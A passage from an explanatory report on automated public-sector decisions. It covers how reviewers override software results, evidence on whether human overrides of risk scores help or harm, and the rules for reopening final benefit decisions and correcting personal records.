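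German law partly guards against this mistake, because discretion normally rules out full automation. Changing "must" to "may" in a law would therefore raise the question of whether the software could still make the decision. The protection is only partial because German lawmakers can authorise automated discretion in a particular field, and a process that involves an official may not count as fully automatic. Ludwigs and Velling also point out that programmers may need considerable time to build a change in the law into a complex system. Legislation is required before automation partly so that lawmakers decide where to accept that delay.

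A tester could have found the Australian fault with one fictional case, in which a job seeker misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but attends that afternoon. The tester would try to record "no reasonable excuse, do not cancel". If the system has no way to save that answer, it can't apply the law.

### What an override screen should record

An override screen lets a reviewer depart from the system's result and leaves a record that others can check. In the invented example below, Daniel forgot a 9 am appointment but came in at 2 pm, and the official decides not to cancel his benefit.

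| Field | Entry in Daniel's case | Why the organisation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's result | Cancel the benefit | To see what the reviewer changed |
| The circumstance | He missed the 9 am appointment and attended at 2 pm | To separate the fact from the reviewer's opinion of it |
| The evidence | The employment provider's attendance log | So that someone else can verify the fact |
| The rule that allows the override | Section 42AF(2), under which the official "may" cancel | To confirm that the power exists |
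| The reviewer's authority | The official's name, role and delegated powers | To confirm that this person holds the power |
| The reasons | He attended within hours, so losing four weeks' payment would be excessive | To explain why the circumstance changes the result |
| Scope | This missed appointment only | To stop the override from carrying over to later cases |

The evidence field needs only enough detail to support the decision. For Anna, "hospital letter seen, confirms treatment from 3 March to 24 May" would do, and the diagnosis can stay out of the file.

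Saving the record has to change what the system does. As with a hold, any program that can stop Daniel's payment must check for the override first.

The screen also needs an option for a reviewer who accepts the circumstance but has no power to act on it. A reviewer would have needed it for the claimant's case in *GL*. By recording these cases, an agency could show lawmakers how often a rule produces results that its own staff think are wrong.

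Without a proper override, staff may change the facts to get the result they want. An Australian official could have saved Daniel's benefit by recording a reasonable excuse that he didn't have, but that would have put a false entry in his record and hidden the missing step from anyone who checked the statistics. For the same reason, an override should leave the original data in place.

If agreeing with the software takes one click and overriding it means filling in seven fields, busy reviewers will have a reason to agree. Where the law grants discretion, the screen should prompt for a short reason either way and should not preselect an answer.

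### Consistency between reviewers

Discretion lets reviewers respond to a person's circumstances, but similar people can then get different results. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 100 cases to each of two reviewers. One spares 60 people from a penalty and the other spares 20. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 cases. If these figures reflect how the two reviewers generally decide, the result for at least 40 in every 100 people depends on which reviewer gets the case.

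The two officials could spare the same number of people and still be inconsistent. If each spared 40 people in every 100, but they spared entirely different kinds of people, they would disagree about 80 cases in every 100. The agency can find out whether they agree only by giving both of them some of the same files.

Written examples and regular discussion of difficult cases can narrow the differences. A rigid instruction, such as "always cancel after a third failure", would make decisions consistent by removing discretion, in effect turning "may" back into "must". The agency can issue a general policy, but reviewers have to remain free to depart from it when a case calls for that.

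Some circumstances come up so often that they no longer need individual judgement. If officials nearly always decide not to penalise people who attend later the same day, the agency could add a field for late attendance and make this its policy. Reviewers could then spend their time on unusual cases, where it is harder to tell whether overrides make decisions more accurate. Ludwigs and Velling accept full automation where general reasons, such as an administrative policy, leave only one lawful answer. They don't think software can yet recognise when the details of an individual case also leave only one.

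### Is a later review enough?

In most cases, UK law now allows automatic decisions with a later review, whereas EU law bans them by default. The main argument for later review is cost. If most decisions are right and few people object, reviewers can concentrate on the disputed ones. But this arrangement corrects a mistake only if the affected person complains.

In an invented example, software approves 9,000 of 10,000 claims and refuses 1,000, 200 of them wrongly. Thirty percent of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, as do 10% of the other 800. Reviewers correct 90% of the wrong refusals they see and leave the correct refusals unchanged.

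| | Review on request | Review of every refusal before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 140 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 54 | 180 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 146 | 20 |

Reviewing every refusal takes 860 more reviews and corrects 126 more mistakes. At £50 a review, that is about £340 for each mistake corrected. If a wrong refusal costs £500, the extra reviews are worthwhile, though they will make claimants wait longer for a decision.

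German authorities already use this asymmetry. Ludwigs and Velling give refusals of favourable decisions as an example of a category that authorities exclude from full automation. The software can approve straightforward applications, and an official looks at those it would reject. This doesn't catch wrong approvals, so it suits programmes where they are less harmful than wrong refusals or where the agency can catch them later.

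In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber for automatic decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The system suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, records that Uber has appealed, so the courts may still disagree with how this regulator applied Article 22.

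Later review is easiest to defend when a mistake does little harm and is quick to reverse, such as an automatic refusal of a store card that an employee can reconsider the next day. The case for it is much weaker when the decision stops someone's income, or when the people affected are unlikely to respond, as with Michigan's fraud findings.

A hold can protect the person's income until the review is over, but it can't make every automatic decision lawful. In Australia, the law required an official to consider whether to cancel a benefit before cancelling it. If a benefit was cancelled automatically without that step, a later review could restore the payment, but the original cancellation would still have been unlawful.

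## When overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them

An official who can override an automated result, like the one in Daniel's case, can still do so badly. Researchers have studied overrides mainly in child protection, criminal justice, hiring and hospitals, where a score predicts how someone will behave or what will happen to them. In most of these studies, the people who overrode the score did worse than the score alone. In the main exceptions, they knew something relevant that the software had missed.

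### A faulty score that staff often ignored

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each case from 1 to 20 using public records. A software fault made some scores wrong, often because a database query returned zero instead of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

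Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, social workers then opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations were often worthwhile.

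Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labels the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate one. Staff investigated 57% of the cases that had this label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases that had it, so they overrode it more often when it was wrong.

The staff had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records to see the history that the query had missed. They had learned the job before the tool was introduced, so newer staff might not do as well. The recalculated score, which the researchers used as the correct answer, is also only a prediction.

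### Overrides of offender risk scores

US federal probation officers use a tool that scores people on 15 factors and places them in one of four risk levels. Officers can then choose a different level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people and found that officers had overridden the tool for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher level. The adjusted levels predicted rearrest less well than the original ones.

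About 45% of these overrides followed a policy that recommends starting sex offenders at the highest level while officers assess them. That policy is mainly a precaution against one serious type of crime, so judging it by how well it predicts arrests of any kind is a little unfair. But the discretionary overrides look poor too, since only 15.0% of the people concerned were rearrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample.

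Overrides also reduced accuracy in studies of other tools. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone who reoffended had a higher risk rating than someone who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. In studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it.

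Caution probably explains part of the decline. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found that 94% of overrides in a sample of 40,539 people in Ontario raised the risk level. An officer who lowers someone's level may be blamed if that person later commits a crime, while few people notice unnecessary supervision. But caution can't be the whole explanation. In one Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues review, officers lowered the level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and the predictions for this group still got worse. In another study in their review, of young offenders in Ohio, the decline was too small to be statistically significant.

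These studies may also underestimate officers' judgment, because an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose an officer correctly sees that 100 people rated low-risk each have a 50% chance of rearrest, and supervises them closely. If that cuts their rearrest rate to 30%, the usual rate for low-risk people, the overrides will look like mistakes.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to measure how overriding the recommended level of supervision affects rearrests among people on parole in Georgia. They took 8,352 cases with scores near the cutoffs between supervision levels, and used the random assignment of parole officers to separate the effect of an override from differences between parolees. Overrides that made supervision stricter reduced rearrests over three years, while those that made it more lenient had no significant effect.

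That is good evidence that supervision works, but it doesn't show that the officers chose the right people. If close supervision reduces crime in general, officers could have got a similar result by picking parolees at random. Benefit decisions about past events largely avoid this problem, because paying Anna now can't change where she was in March.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three ranked groups, but managers could still hire whoever they wanted. A manager made an exception by hiring someone from a lower group while an applicant from a higher one went unhired (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions made worse hires on average.

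The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, but a manager might reasonably care about other things. The same problem arises in child protection, where tools often predict whether a child will be removed from home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out that a child can be in danger and need help without needing to be removed (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). Staff who investigate such a case despite a low score may be right, even though their decision would be counted as a mistake because the child was not removed.

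Bail decisions suit this kind of research better because the law gives judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while limiting how many miss court or commit a new offence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override a risk tool.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the results with those expected from releasing the 80 whom the tool rated safest. This keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled merely because more releases lead to more offences. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the decisions of other judges. They could do so because cases were assigned to judges roughly at random and some judges released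 people whom others would have jailed.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by overriding at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on file, so the difference in their results seems to come from how they used information outside the file. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. They also used information that the tool lacked, but it had little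 to do with the defendant in front of them.

### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm overall can still have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) propose testing for this knowledge by grouping cases that the algorithm can't distinguish, then checking whether the expert's decisions match the outcomes within each group.

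In a hypothetical example, 200 flagged claimants have identical files. A reviewer says 100 of them are eligible, and the agency then investigates all 200.

| | Eligible among the 100 the reviewer would clear | Eligible among the other 100 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with extra knowledge | 80 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer without it | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The covariance measures whether two things tend to occur together. Here it is the share of claimants who are both cleared by the reviewer and eligible, minus the share cleared times the share eligible. For the first reviewer that is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. Since the files are identical, this reviewer must have learned something that wasn't in them, perhaps in a telephone call.

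Real files are rarely identical. Alur and colleagues studied patients who came to emergency departments with internal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and they had a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient. Even after the researchers simplified those facts, the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of them too small to test.

They therefore grouped patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type could usefully tell apart. If *X* is the recorded data, *Y* the outcome and *F* the set of algorithms under consideration, a group *S* qualifies when

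|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α* for every *f* in *F*,

where *α* is a small number. In other words, once we know that a patient is in the group, no algorithm in the set says much more about the outcome. With simple decision trees as the algorithms, this produced seven groups. Doctors' decisions still helped to predict which patients in these groups would need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital.

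Admitted patients can get urgent treatment more easily, which could explain some of that link. The problem is smaller because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. The result also applies only to simple decision trees, and a more complex algorithm might find patterns in the same nine facts that these trees miss.

The doctors' extra knowledge did not make them more accurate overall. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 was correct 66% of the time, but it missed 3% of the patients who needed admission, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Adding the doctors' decisions to the algorithm's predictions did not significantly reduce the average error.

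The doctors' judgement was more useful for some groups of patients than for others. One policy used the doctor's judgement for only one of the seven groups and automated the other decisions, 86% of the total. It admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77% under the doctors alone. It admitted 97.4% of those who did need it, but medical guidelines call for 99%, so a hospital shouldn't adopt the policy as it stands. A benefits agency could use the same method to find the types of case in which its reviewers improve decisions.

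### Why more context often adds little

Iakovlev and Liang's warning about relying on a few well-chosen facts comes from a model that describes a person with *n* yes-or-no facts. The evaluator wants to know something about the person, such as how ill they are, which is an unknown function *f* of all *n* facts. An evaluator who sees only some of the facts averages *f* over everyone who would match on those facts.

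Everybody sees certain standard facts, such as a patient's medical history. The *value of context* is the most that a person can gain when the human evaluator also sees a few other facts chosen to suit them:

*v* = max over *H* of *U*(*H*) − *U*(∅).

*H* is a set of extra facts small enough for the human to take in. *U*(*H*) is the person's payoff when the evaluator sees these extra facts, and *U*(∅) is the payoff when the evaluator sees only the standard facts.

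The main theorem assumes that nobody knows in advance which of the extra facts matter, or whether a yes is better news than a no. It also assumes that describing people with more facts doesn't make the truth more or less predictable overall. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

For example, if a case has 20 extra facts and the human sees two of them, 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations of the other 18 are possible. An average over that many combinations hardly differs from the average for everyone. If the values of *f* are independent, the standard deviation of this average is 1/512 of that among individuals. Even if the human chooses the most favourable of the 211 sets of up to two facts, the estimate will typically move by less than 1% of the standard deviation among individuals. An algorithm that sees 18 of the 20 facts averages over only four combinations,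 so its estimate can be much closer to the individual's value of *f*.

Whether a person should prefer the algorithm also depends on the shape of their payoff. Someone who benefits from accuracy, such as a patient who needs the right diagnosis, has a *convex* payoff and should prefer the algorithm once

(*a* − *h*)*n* − ½ log₂ *n* − 1 > log₂ *C*.

Here *a* and *h* are the shares of facts that the algorithm and the human see, and *C* limits how steep the payoff can be relative to how sharply it curves. The earlier figure of 14 facts uses *a* = 0.9, *h* = 0.1 and *C* = 100, which make the left side 8.3 and the right side 6.6. By this formula, 12 facts would be enough.

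With a *concave* payoff, the same condition favours the human. Suppose an employer pays each worker what an evaluator thinks they are worth. A well-informed evaluator would value half the workers at £20,000 and half at £40,000, while one who knows little would value everybody at about £30,000. A worker who fears the low wage more than they hope for the high one will prefer the less informed evaluator, which in this case is the human.

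Neither result applies directly to a yes-or-no benefit decision. Both assume that a slight change in the evaluation changes the payoff only slightly, but near an income limit, even a tiny shift in the estimate can determine whether someone gets the full benefit or nothing.

### Do broken legs escape the theorem?

Iakovlev and Liang's exception for facts with a known effect would cover a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. In a simple version, the true value lies between −1 and 1, so the evaluator's starting estimate is 0. If a known fact narrows that range to between 0 and 1, the estimate rises to ½, however many other facts remain unknown.

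The theorem can also fail when few facts matter and the person can mention all of them. A job applicant who knows that only ten facts are relevant may be able to cover them in an interview.

Meehl's broken leg meets the first condition because its effect is known. It doesn't meet the second, because many other things affect whether Professor Glotz goes out, but one condition is enough. Anna's reason for being abroad meets both, because the regulations state how medical treatment affects the time limit and list only a few grounds for a longer absence. A reviewer's feeling that a claimant "seems settled here" meets neither unless the reviewer can name the facts behind it and explain why they matter.

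Once the evaluator has accounted for the known facts, the theorem applies again to the remaining facts. A reviewer who has learned about the broken leg should therefore expect to gain little by asking Glotz about everything else in his life.

The model favors the human by assuming that both evaluators draw the right conclusion from what they see, which most of the bail judges did not do. But it also puts the human at a disadvantage by leaving out information that a human can obtain and an algorithm can't, such as what a caller says on a hotline.

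### New facts and second opinions

Together, these results support overrides based on a new fact that someone else can check and that is known to bear on the outcome. They give much less support to overrides based on a second opinion about facts the system has already counted.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, sorted federal probation officers' written reasons for discretionary overrides. Officers cited drug or alcohol problems in 35% of these overrides, employment in 12% and criminal history in 11%. The risk tool already scores all three, so raising someone's risk level for one of them can count the same fact twice. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or collecting fines, seemed to concern the officer's workload more than the person's risk.

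| Reason for the override | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong | A ferry ticket shows that Anna came home after five weeks | Correct the record and apply the rule again |
| The system lacks a fact with a known effect | A borrower's income fell last year because of an operation, and she is now back at work full-time | Check the fact and override the result for this case |
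| The score measures only part of what matters | A child needs help but not removal from home | State the other aim and decide on it separately |
| The reviewer weighs the same facts differently | A lender's model already counts changes of address, and the reviewer thinks the applicant moves too often | Keep the result unless such overrides have proved more accurate |

The distinction rests on comparisons between quite different settings, and between better and worse judges in one city. No study here required a randomly chosen group of reviewers to produce new evidence and compared their accuracy with that of other reviewers. The distinction is a reasonable basis for designing a process, but an agency should check that it holds for its own cases.

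In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame to junior staff. Green compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that rely on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. In much of that research, people trusted bad results and rejected good ones. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

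Green is right that having a person involved doesn't make a system safe. But most of this research concerns predictions or judgements of likeness, and Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception. The research gives little reason to doubt that an official can read a hospital letter and apply a twelve-week limit.

### Reminding reviewers what the model cannot see

Reviewers can add missing information more easily if they know what is missing. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether telling them this helps. They asked 664 people to predict house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and the quality of the materials.

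One group received no reminder of this, a second was told once at the start, and a third saw a reminder with every house. All the groups predicted prices better than the model alone.

| Group | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| No reminder | US$17,466 |
| One reminder at the start | US$15,560 |
| A reminder with every house | US$20,226 |

The constant reminders changed how people combined the model's prediction with the missing facts, but the gain in accuracy over the group with no reminder was not statistically significant. The single reminder made less experienced people perform worse. They may have realised that they should adjust the prediction but not known by how much.

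The test may have been too easy to show a benefit. Participants could quickly scan all eight facts, and they saw the true prices during 12 practice rounds, so most learned which facts mattered anyway. A benefits official may have a 60-page file and never learn whether a decision was right. A reminder could help more there, but it should name the missing fact and explain its effect. For example, "This check does not cover ferries, so ask how the claimant came home" is more useful than a general warning that the data may be incomplete.

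### What limits on overrides cost

Agencies often limit overrides by requiring written reasons or a second signature. Federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval for every override and a detailed justification for discretionary ones, but their overrides still made predictions worse. A supervisor who reads the same file may share the officer's opinion.

It would probably help more to ask reviewers what they know that the system did not use, and how they know it. This would stop most overrides that only repeat facts the system has already scored, but it could also stop good overrides when the person affected can't get documents. A carer without a doctor's letter may still be telling the truth, so reviewers should be able to accept a credible statement or a phone call to someone who knows the facts.

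Requiring a second official to approve overrides takes staff time and can discourage good overrides. In an invented example, officials want to make 100 overrides in favour of claimants, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A right override prevents a loss of £500, and a wrong one costs £400. Each review by a second official costs £30 in staff time, and the reviews block 20 of the wrong overrides and a tenth of the right ones. The second column shows the result if the extra work also stops officials from proposing ten of the right overrides.

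| | All 100 proposed | Ten right overrides never proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by blocking 20 wrong overrides | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Lost on right overrides blocked or not proposed | £3,000 | £7,500 |
| Staff time | £3,000 | £2,700 |
| Net result | £2,000 gain | £2,200 loss |

The agency would see only the overrides that officials proposed, so it could easily believe that overrides were improving its decisions when they were making them worse.

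A limit on only one kind of decision also pushes officials towards the other. If an official can confirm a refusal alone but needs a signature to pay, more people will probably be refused, whatever their circumstances. Research on bail suggests how strong such pressures can be. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences a judge might face for a decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Public pressure changed these decisions without noticeably improving them.

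Green would first require the agency to publish evidence that its planned oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm for important decisions. This would catch a badly designed review process before it harmed anybody, but it would also delay useful systems, and there may be no evidence for a new process until someone has tried it.

An agency could also give more freedom to reviewers whose overrides usually prove right. The bail study supports this in principle, because a rule strict enough to restrain the weakest judges would also have stopped the best ones from improving on the tool. But it takes many cases to tell strong reviewers from weak ones. A reviewer who gets 12 of 20 overrides right may just be lucky, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for 60 of 100. Many reviewers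 will never make 100 overrides whose results anyone can check, so most agencies will have to set limits by the type of reason for the override instead of the reviewer's record.

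## Reopening a decided case and correcting the record

A reviewer can override a result only while the case is open. The missing fact may turn up after the time for an appeal has passed and the decision has become *final*. Anna might find her ferry ticket a year after HMRC ended her benefit. The rules for reopening closed cases determine whether the ticket can still help her.

### Finality and accuracy

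Finality protects people as well as agencies. A family whose claim succeeded last year can plan around the money only if officials can't easily take the award back. Evidence also gets worse with age, as doctors retire and clinics destroy old files. Every reopened case delays someone waiting for a first decision. But when officials wrongly refuse a continuing benefit, they harm the claimant again every month.

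If a second look costs £200 and correcting a mistake saves £4,000 (both invented figures), looking again is worthwhile when more than one request in twenty succeeds. This is the main reason reopening rules require new evidence, since someone who sends the same letter again will probably get the same answer.

Lawmakers can set separate limits on how long an agency must accept late evidence and how far back it pays. An agency that fears large bills for old mistakes can therefore cap the arrears and still correct the decision for the future.

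In April, Devlin (2026), a senior official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), used the argument about delay against a bill that would give veterans longer to submit evidence on appeal. Cases took an average of seven to ten years to resolve fully under the system that VA replaced in 2019, and Devlin told senators that cases finish more than seven years faster under the new one. That comparison overstates the improvement because the new system started in February 2019, so no finished case could have taken much more than seven years, and the slowest cases are still open. Current waits, which are more informative, average just over seven months for appeals without new evidence and under a year for appeals with it. This suggests that a limited chance to add evidence lengthens an appeal by months rather than years.

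### Three reopening rules

| | US Social Security disability insurance | US veterans' supplemental claims | Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, section 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The claimant or the agency | The claimant | The person affected |
| Grounds | Any reason at first; later, good cause such as new evidence that would have changed the result | Evidence the officials did not have that tends to prove or disprove a point at issue | New evidence that would have led to a better result, a change in the facts or the law, or serious flaws such as a forged document |
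| Time limit | 12 months for any reason, four years for good cause, none for fraud and some other grounds | None | Three months from learning of the ground |
| Must the agency decide again? | No, but it usually does | Yes, if the evidence qualifies | Yes, if the conditions are met |
| How far back a correction pays | To the original claim | To the original claim if the veteran files within a year of the last decision, otherwise to the date of filing | Depends on the law that governs the decision |

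SSA's *Conditions for reopening* counts the US Social Security time limits from the notice of the first decision, so a claimant who spends two years on appeals uses up half of the four years allowed for good cause. SSA's *Conditions for reopening* for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with very little money, allows only two years for good cause. The shorter limit is hard to defend, since these claimants are probably the least able to obtain medical evidence quickly.

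SSA's *Reopening for Good Cause* (2017), part of the agency's manual, gives the example of an official who refused a claim because they expected a broken hip to heal within 12 months. If later records show that it didn't, the agency can reopen the refusal. A new interpretation of the law is not good cause, even if the agency would now decide the case differently. The manual also makes allowances for people who missed the appeal deadline because of mental incapacity, if nobody was legally responsible for pursuing the claim for them.

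Under the regulation reproduced by Casemine, a legal database, the agency "may" reopen a final decision. In practice, it usually reopens a case that meets the conditions, according to SSA's *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*. But claimants it turns down have little recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that federal courts generally can't review a refusal to reopen.

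Veterans have a stronger right to a new decision. eCFR's *Supplemental claims* requires VA to decide again once it has new and relevant evidence, and to help the veteran get that evidence. Under eCFR's *Review of decisions*, each decision starts a new one-year period in which the veteran can file again and keep the original date. Federal Register's *VA Claims and Appeals Modernization* (2019) explains that a veteran can lose an appeal, learn from the ruling what evidence was missing, and submit it without losing any back payments.

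Section 51 puts more responsibility on the person. Someone who holds on to a helpful document for four months has missed the deadline, and the authority can reject a ground if the person was grossly at fault for not raising it earlier. German social benefits fall under section 44 of Book X of the Social Code instead, which requires the authority to correct a wrong refusal even after it has become final, normally with up to four years of arrears.

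Under all three rules, the old decision stays in force while the agency considers the request. That is reasonable when the new evidence is weak. If the evidence appears to settle the matter, as Anna's ferry ticket would, the agency could resume payment at once and finish its checks afterwards.

Reopening a case can also take away a benefit already awarded. Social Security can reopen an award for any reason within the first 12 months, so the money isn't fully secure until that period ends. Germany's Section 51 works only in the person's favour, and separate rules protect people who have relied on a favourable decision.

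### One late medical report under two rules

Ruth is a fictional former soldier with a damaged spine. On 1 January 2023 she claims Social Security disability insurance and veterans' compensation. Both agencies refuse her claims on 1 July because the file doesn't show how severe the damage is or connect it with a fall noted in her army records. The specialist who examined her that spring later writes a report that fills both gaps. Suppose each benefit would have paid US$1,000 a month from the day she claimed.

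| Ruth sends the report | Social Security | Veterans' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024, nine months after the refusals | Can reopen for any reason and pay US$15,000 in arrears | Must decide again and pay US$15,000 in arrears |
| 1 January 2026, after 30 months | Can reopen for good cause and pay US$36,000 | Must decide again, but pays nothing for the past |
| 1 July 2028, after five years | Normally too late, so she has to make a new claim | Must decide again, but pays nothing for the past |

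After 30 months, the same report is worth US$36,000 more under the Social Security rule than under the veterans' rule. After five years, the veterans' rule is better for her because VA will pay her from then on, while a new Social Security claim may fail. Disability insurance depends on recent work, and she may have been out of work too long.

The strength of the report matters too. If the specialist had written only that the fall could have caused the damage, VA would still have to reconsider, because the report tends to prove the connection. After the first year, Social Security would reopen only if the report would have changed the result.

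VA does pay from the original date, however late the request, if the missing evidence is an official service record that existed when it first decided, or if its decision contained a "clear and unmistakable error". But failing to gather evidence doesn't count as such an error, so if VA should have asked Ruth's specialist for a report in 2023 and didn't, she still loses three years of arrears if she sends it in 2026. A fairer rule would use the original date whenever the agency should have found the gap itself.

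### Evidence the agency did not gather, or lost

Veterans can appeal a refusal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which normally has to grant or deny the claim on the evidence it has. Liermann (2023), testifying for the charity Disabled American Veterans, explained that the Board can instead send a case back if the benefits office failed to gather evidence it should have obtained before deciding.

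The latest figures, in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026), show that the Board sent back 29% of cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and in another 10% it granted part of the claim and sent part back. These are appealed cases, so the rate for all refusals is probably lower. A review of cases returned in 2023 found that most involved medical examinations and opinions. An official who had listed the operative facts at the start might have ordered many of those examinations years earlier. If the benefits office refuses a returned claim again, the case goes back to the Board only if the veteran files another appeal.

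Hennings, a former judge at the Board who now works for a law firm that represents veterans, also compares the two ways of asking the benefits office to reconsider a decision.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Requests | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim, with new evidence | 685,669 | 48% |
| Higher-level review, on the existing file | 283,975 | 24% |

The figures fit the idea that missing evidence causes more wrong refusals than poor reasoning does, but they don't establish it. A 2022 law extended benefits to millions of veterans exposed to toxic substances, so some supplemental claims succeeded because the rules had changed. VA's count of supplemental claims also includes cases that the Board has sent back. When a higher-level reviewer finds that the office should have gathered more evidence, the case moves to the supplemental route and doesn't count as a grant.

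The success rate is still far above the one in twenty that would justify a second look in the earlier example, so a stricter test for new evidence would probably shut out many valid claims. Lemay (2025), also of Disabled American Veterans, objects that even the present test lets VA decline to consider a claim's merits, and supports a bill that would stop the Board from rejecting an appeal only because it fails that test.

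Sometimes an agency already had the missing evidence when it made its decision. Social Security's manual describes a case in which a claimant handed in a medical report at a local office, but nobody added it to the file until the decision was final. The manual treats this as an obvious error, and therefore as good cause to reopen the decision. After four years, it is less clear whether the decision can be reopened, because the rule that allows correction at any time covers errors in evidence that officials "considered", and nobody had considered this report.

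VA's inspector general found that staff did not always follow the procedure for labelling mail as unidentifiable, so VA could not be sure it had considered all the evidence people sent (VA OIG, 2026). The inspectors estimated that this had caused at least US$822,000 in underpayments since July 2018. A reopening rule can address this problem by counting evidence from the day the agency received it, whether or not it reached the file.

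A right to reopen a case also depends on someone reading the new evidence. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* describes a veteran who submitted a note from a VA doctor linking more of his health problems to his service. VA refused again within days, and documents NOTUS reviewed show that the official had not assessed the note. VA responds that its measured accuracy has risen, to about 83% of claims free of errors. One case can't refute that figure, but requiring the official to explain in the refusal letter why the new evidence fell short would have exposed the omission immediately.

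### When the decision is corrected but the record is not

Even if HMRC accepts Anna's ferry ticket and restores her benefit, the Home Office data will still show a flight out on 3 March and no return until 26 May. The same mistake can happen again until somebody corrects or completes the entry, as with the outdated citizenship entries in Texas.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed, including through a supplementary statement. The UK has kept this right. The option to add a statement suits Anna well, because the entry for her flight is accurate and she only needs to add to it. Her statement could read: "I returned to the UK by ferry on 7 April. HMRC has seen the ticket." It will help only if the software that searches for absences takes account of it.

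Organisations can ask for proof before correcting a record, within limits. In *Deldits* (March 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a refugee whom Hungary had registered under the wrong gender. It held that the authority could require relevant and sufficient evidence to support the correction, but not proof of surgery.

Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects data must tell everyone to whom it has disclosed them, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks. If the Home Office completes Anna's travel record, it has to tell HMRC, but Article 19 doesn't require HMRC to tell the Home Office, which supplied the data, when HMRC corrects its own copy. Anna should therefore send her request to the Home Office as well, though HMRC could make this unnecessary by routinely passing every correction to the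 source.

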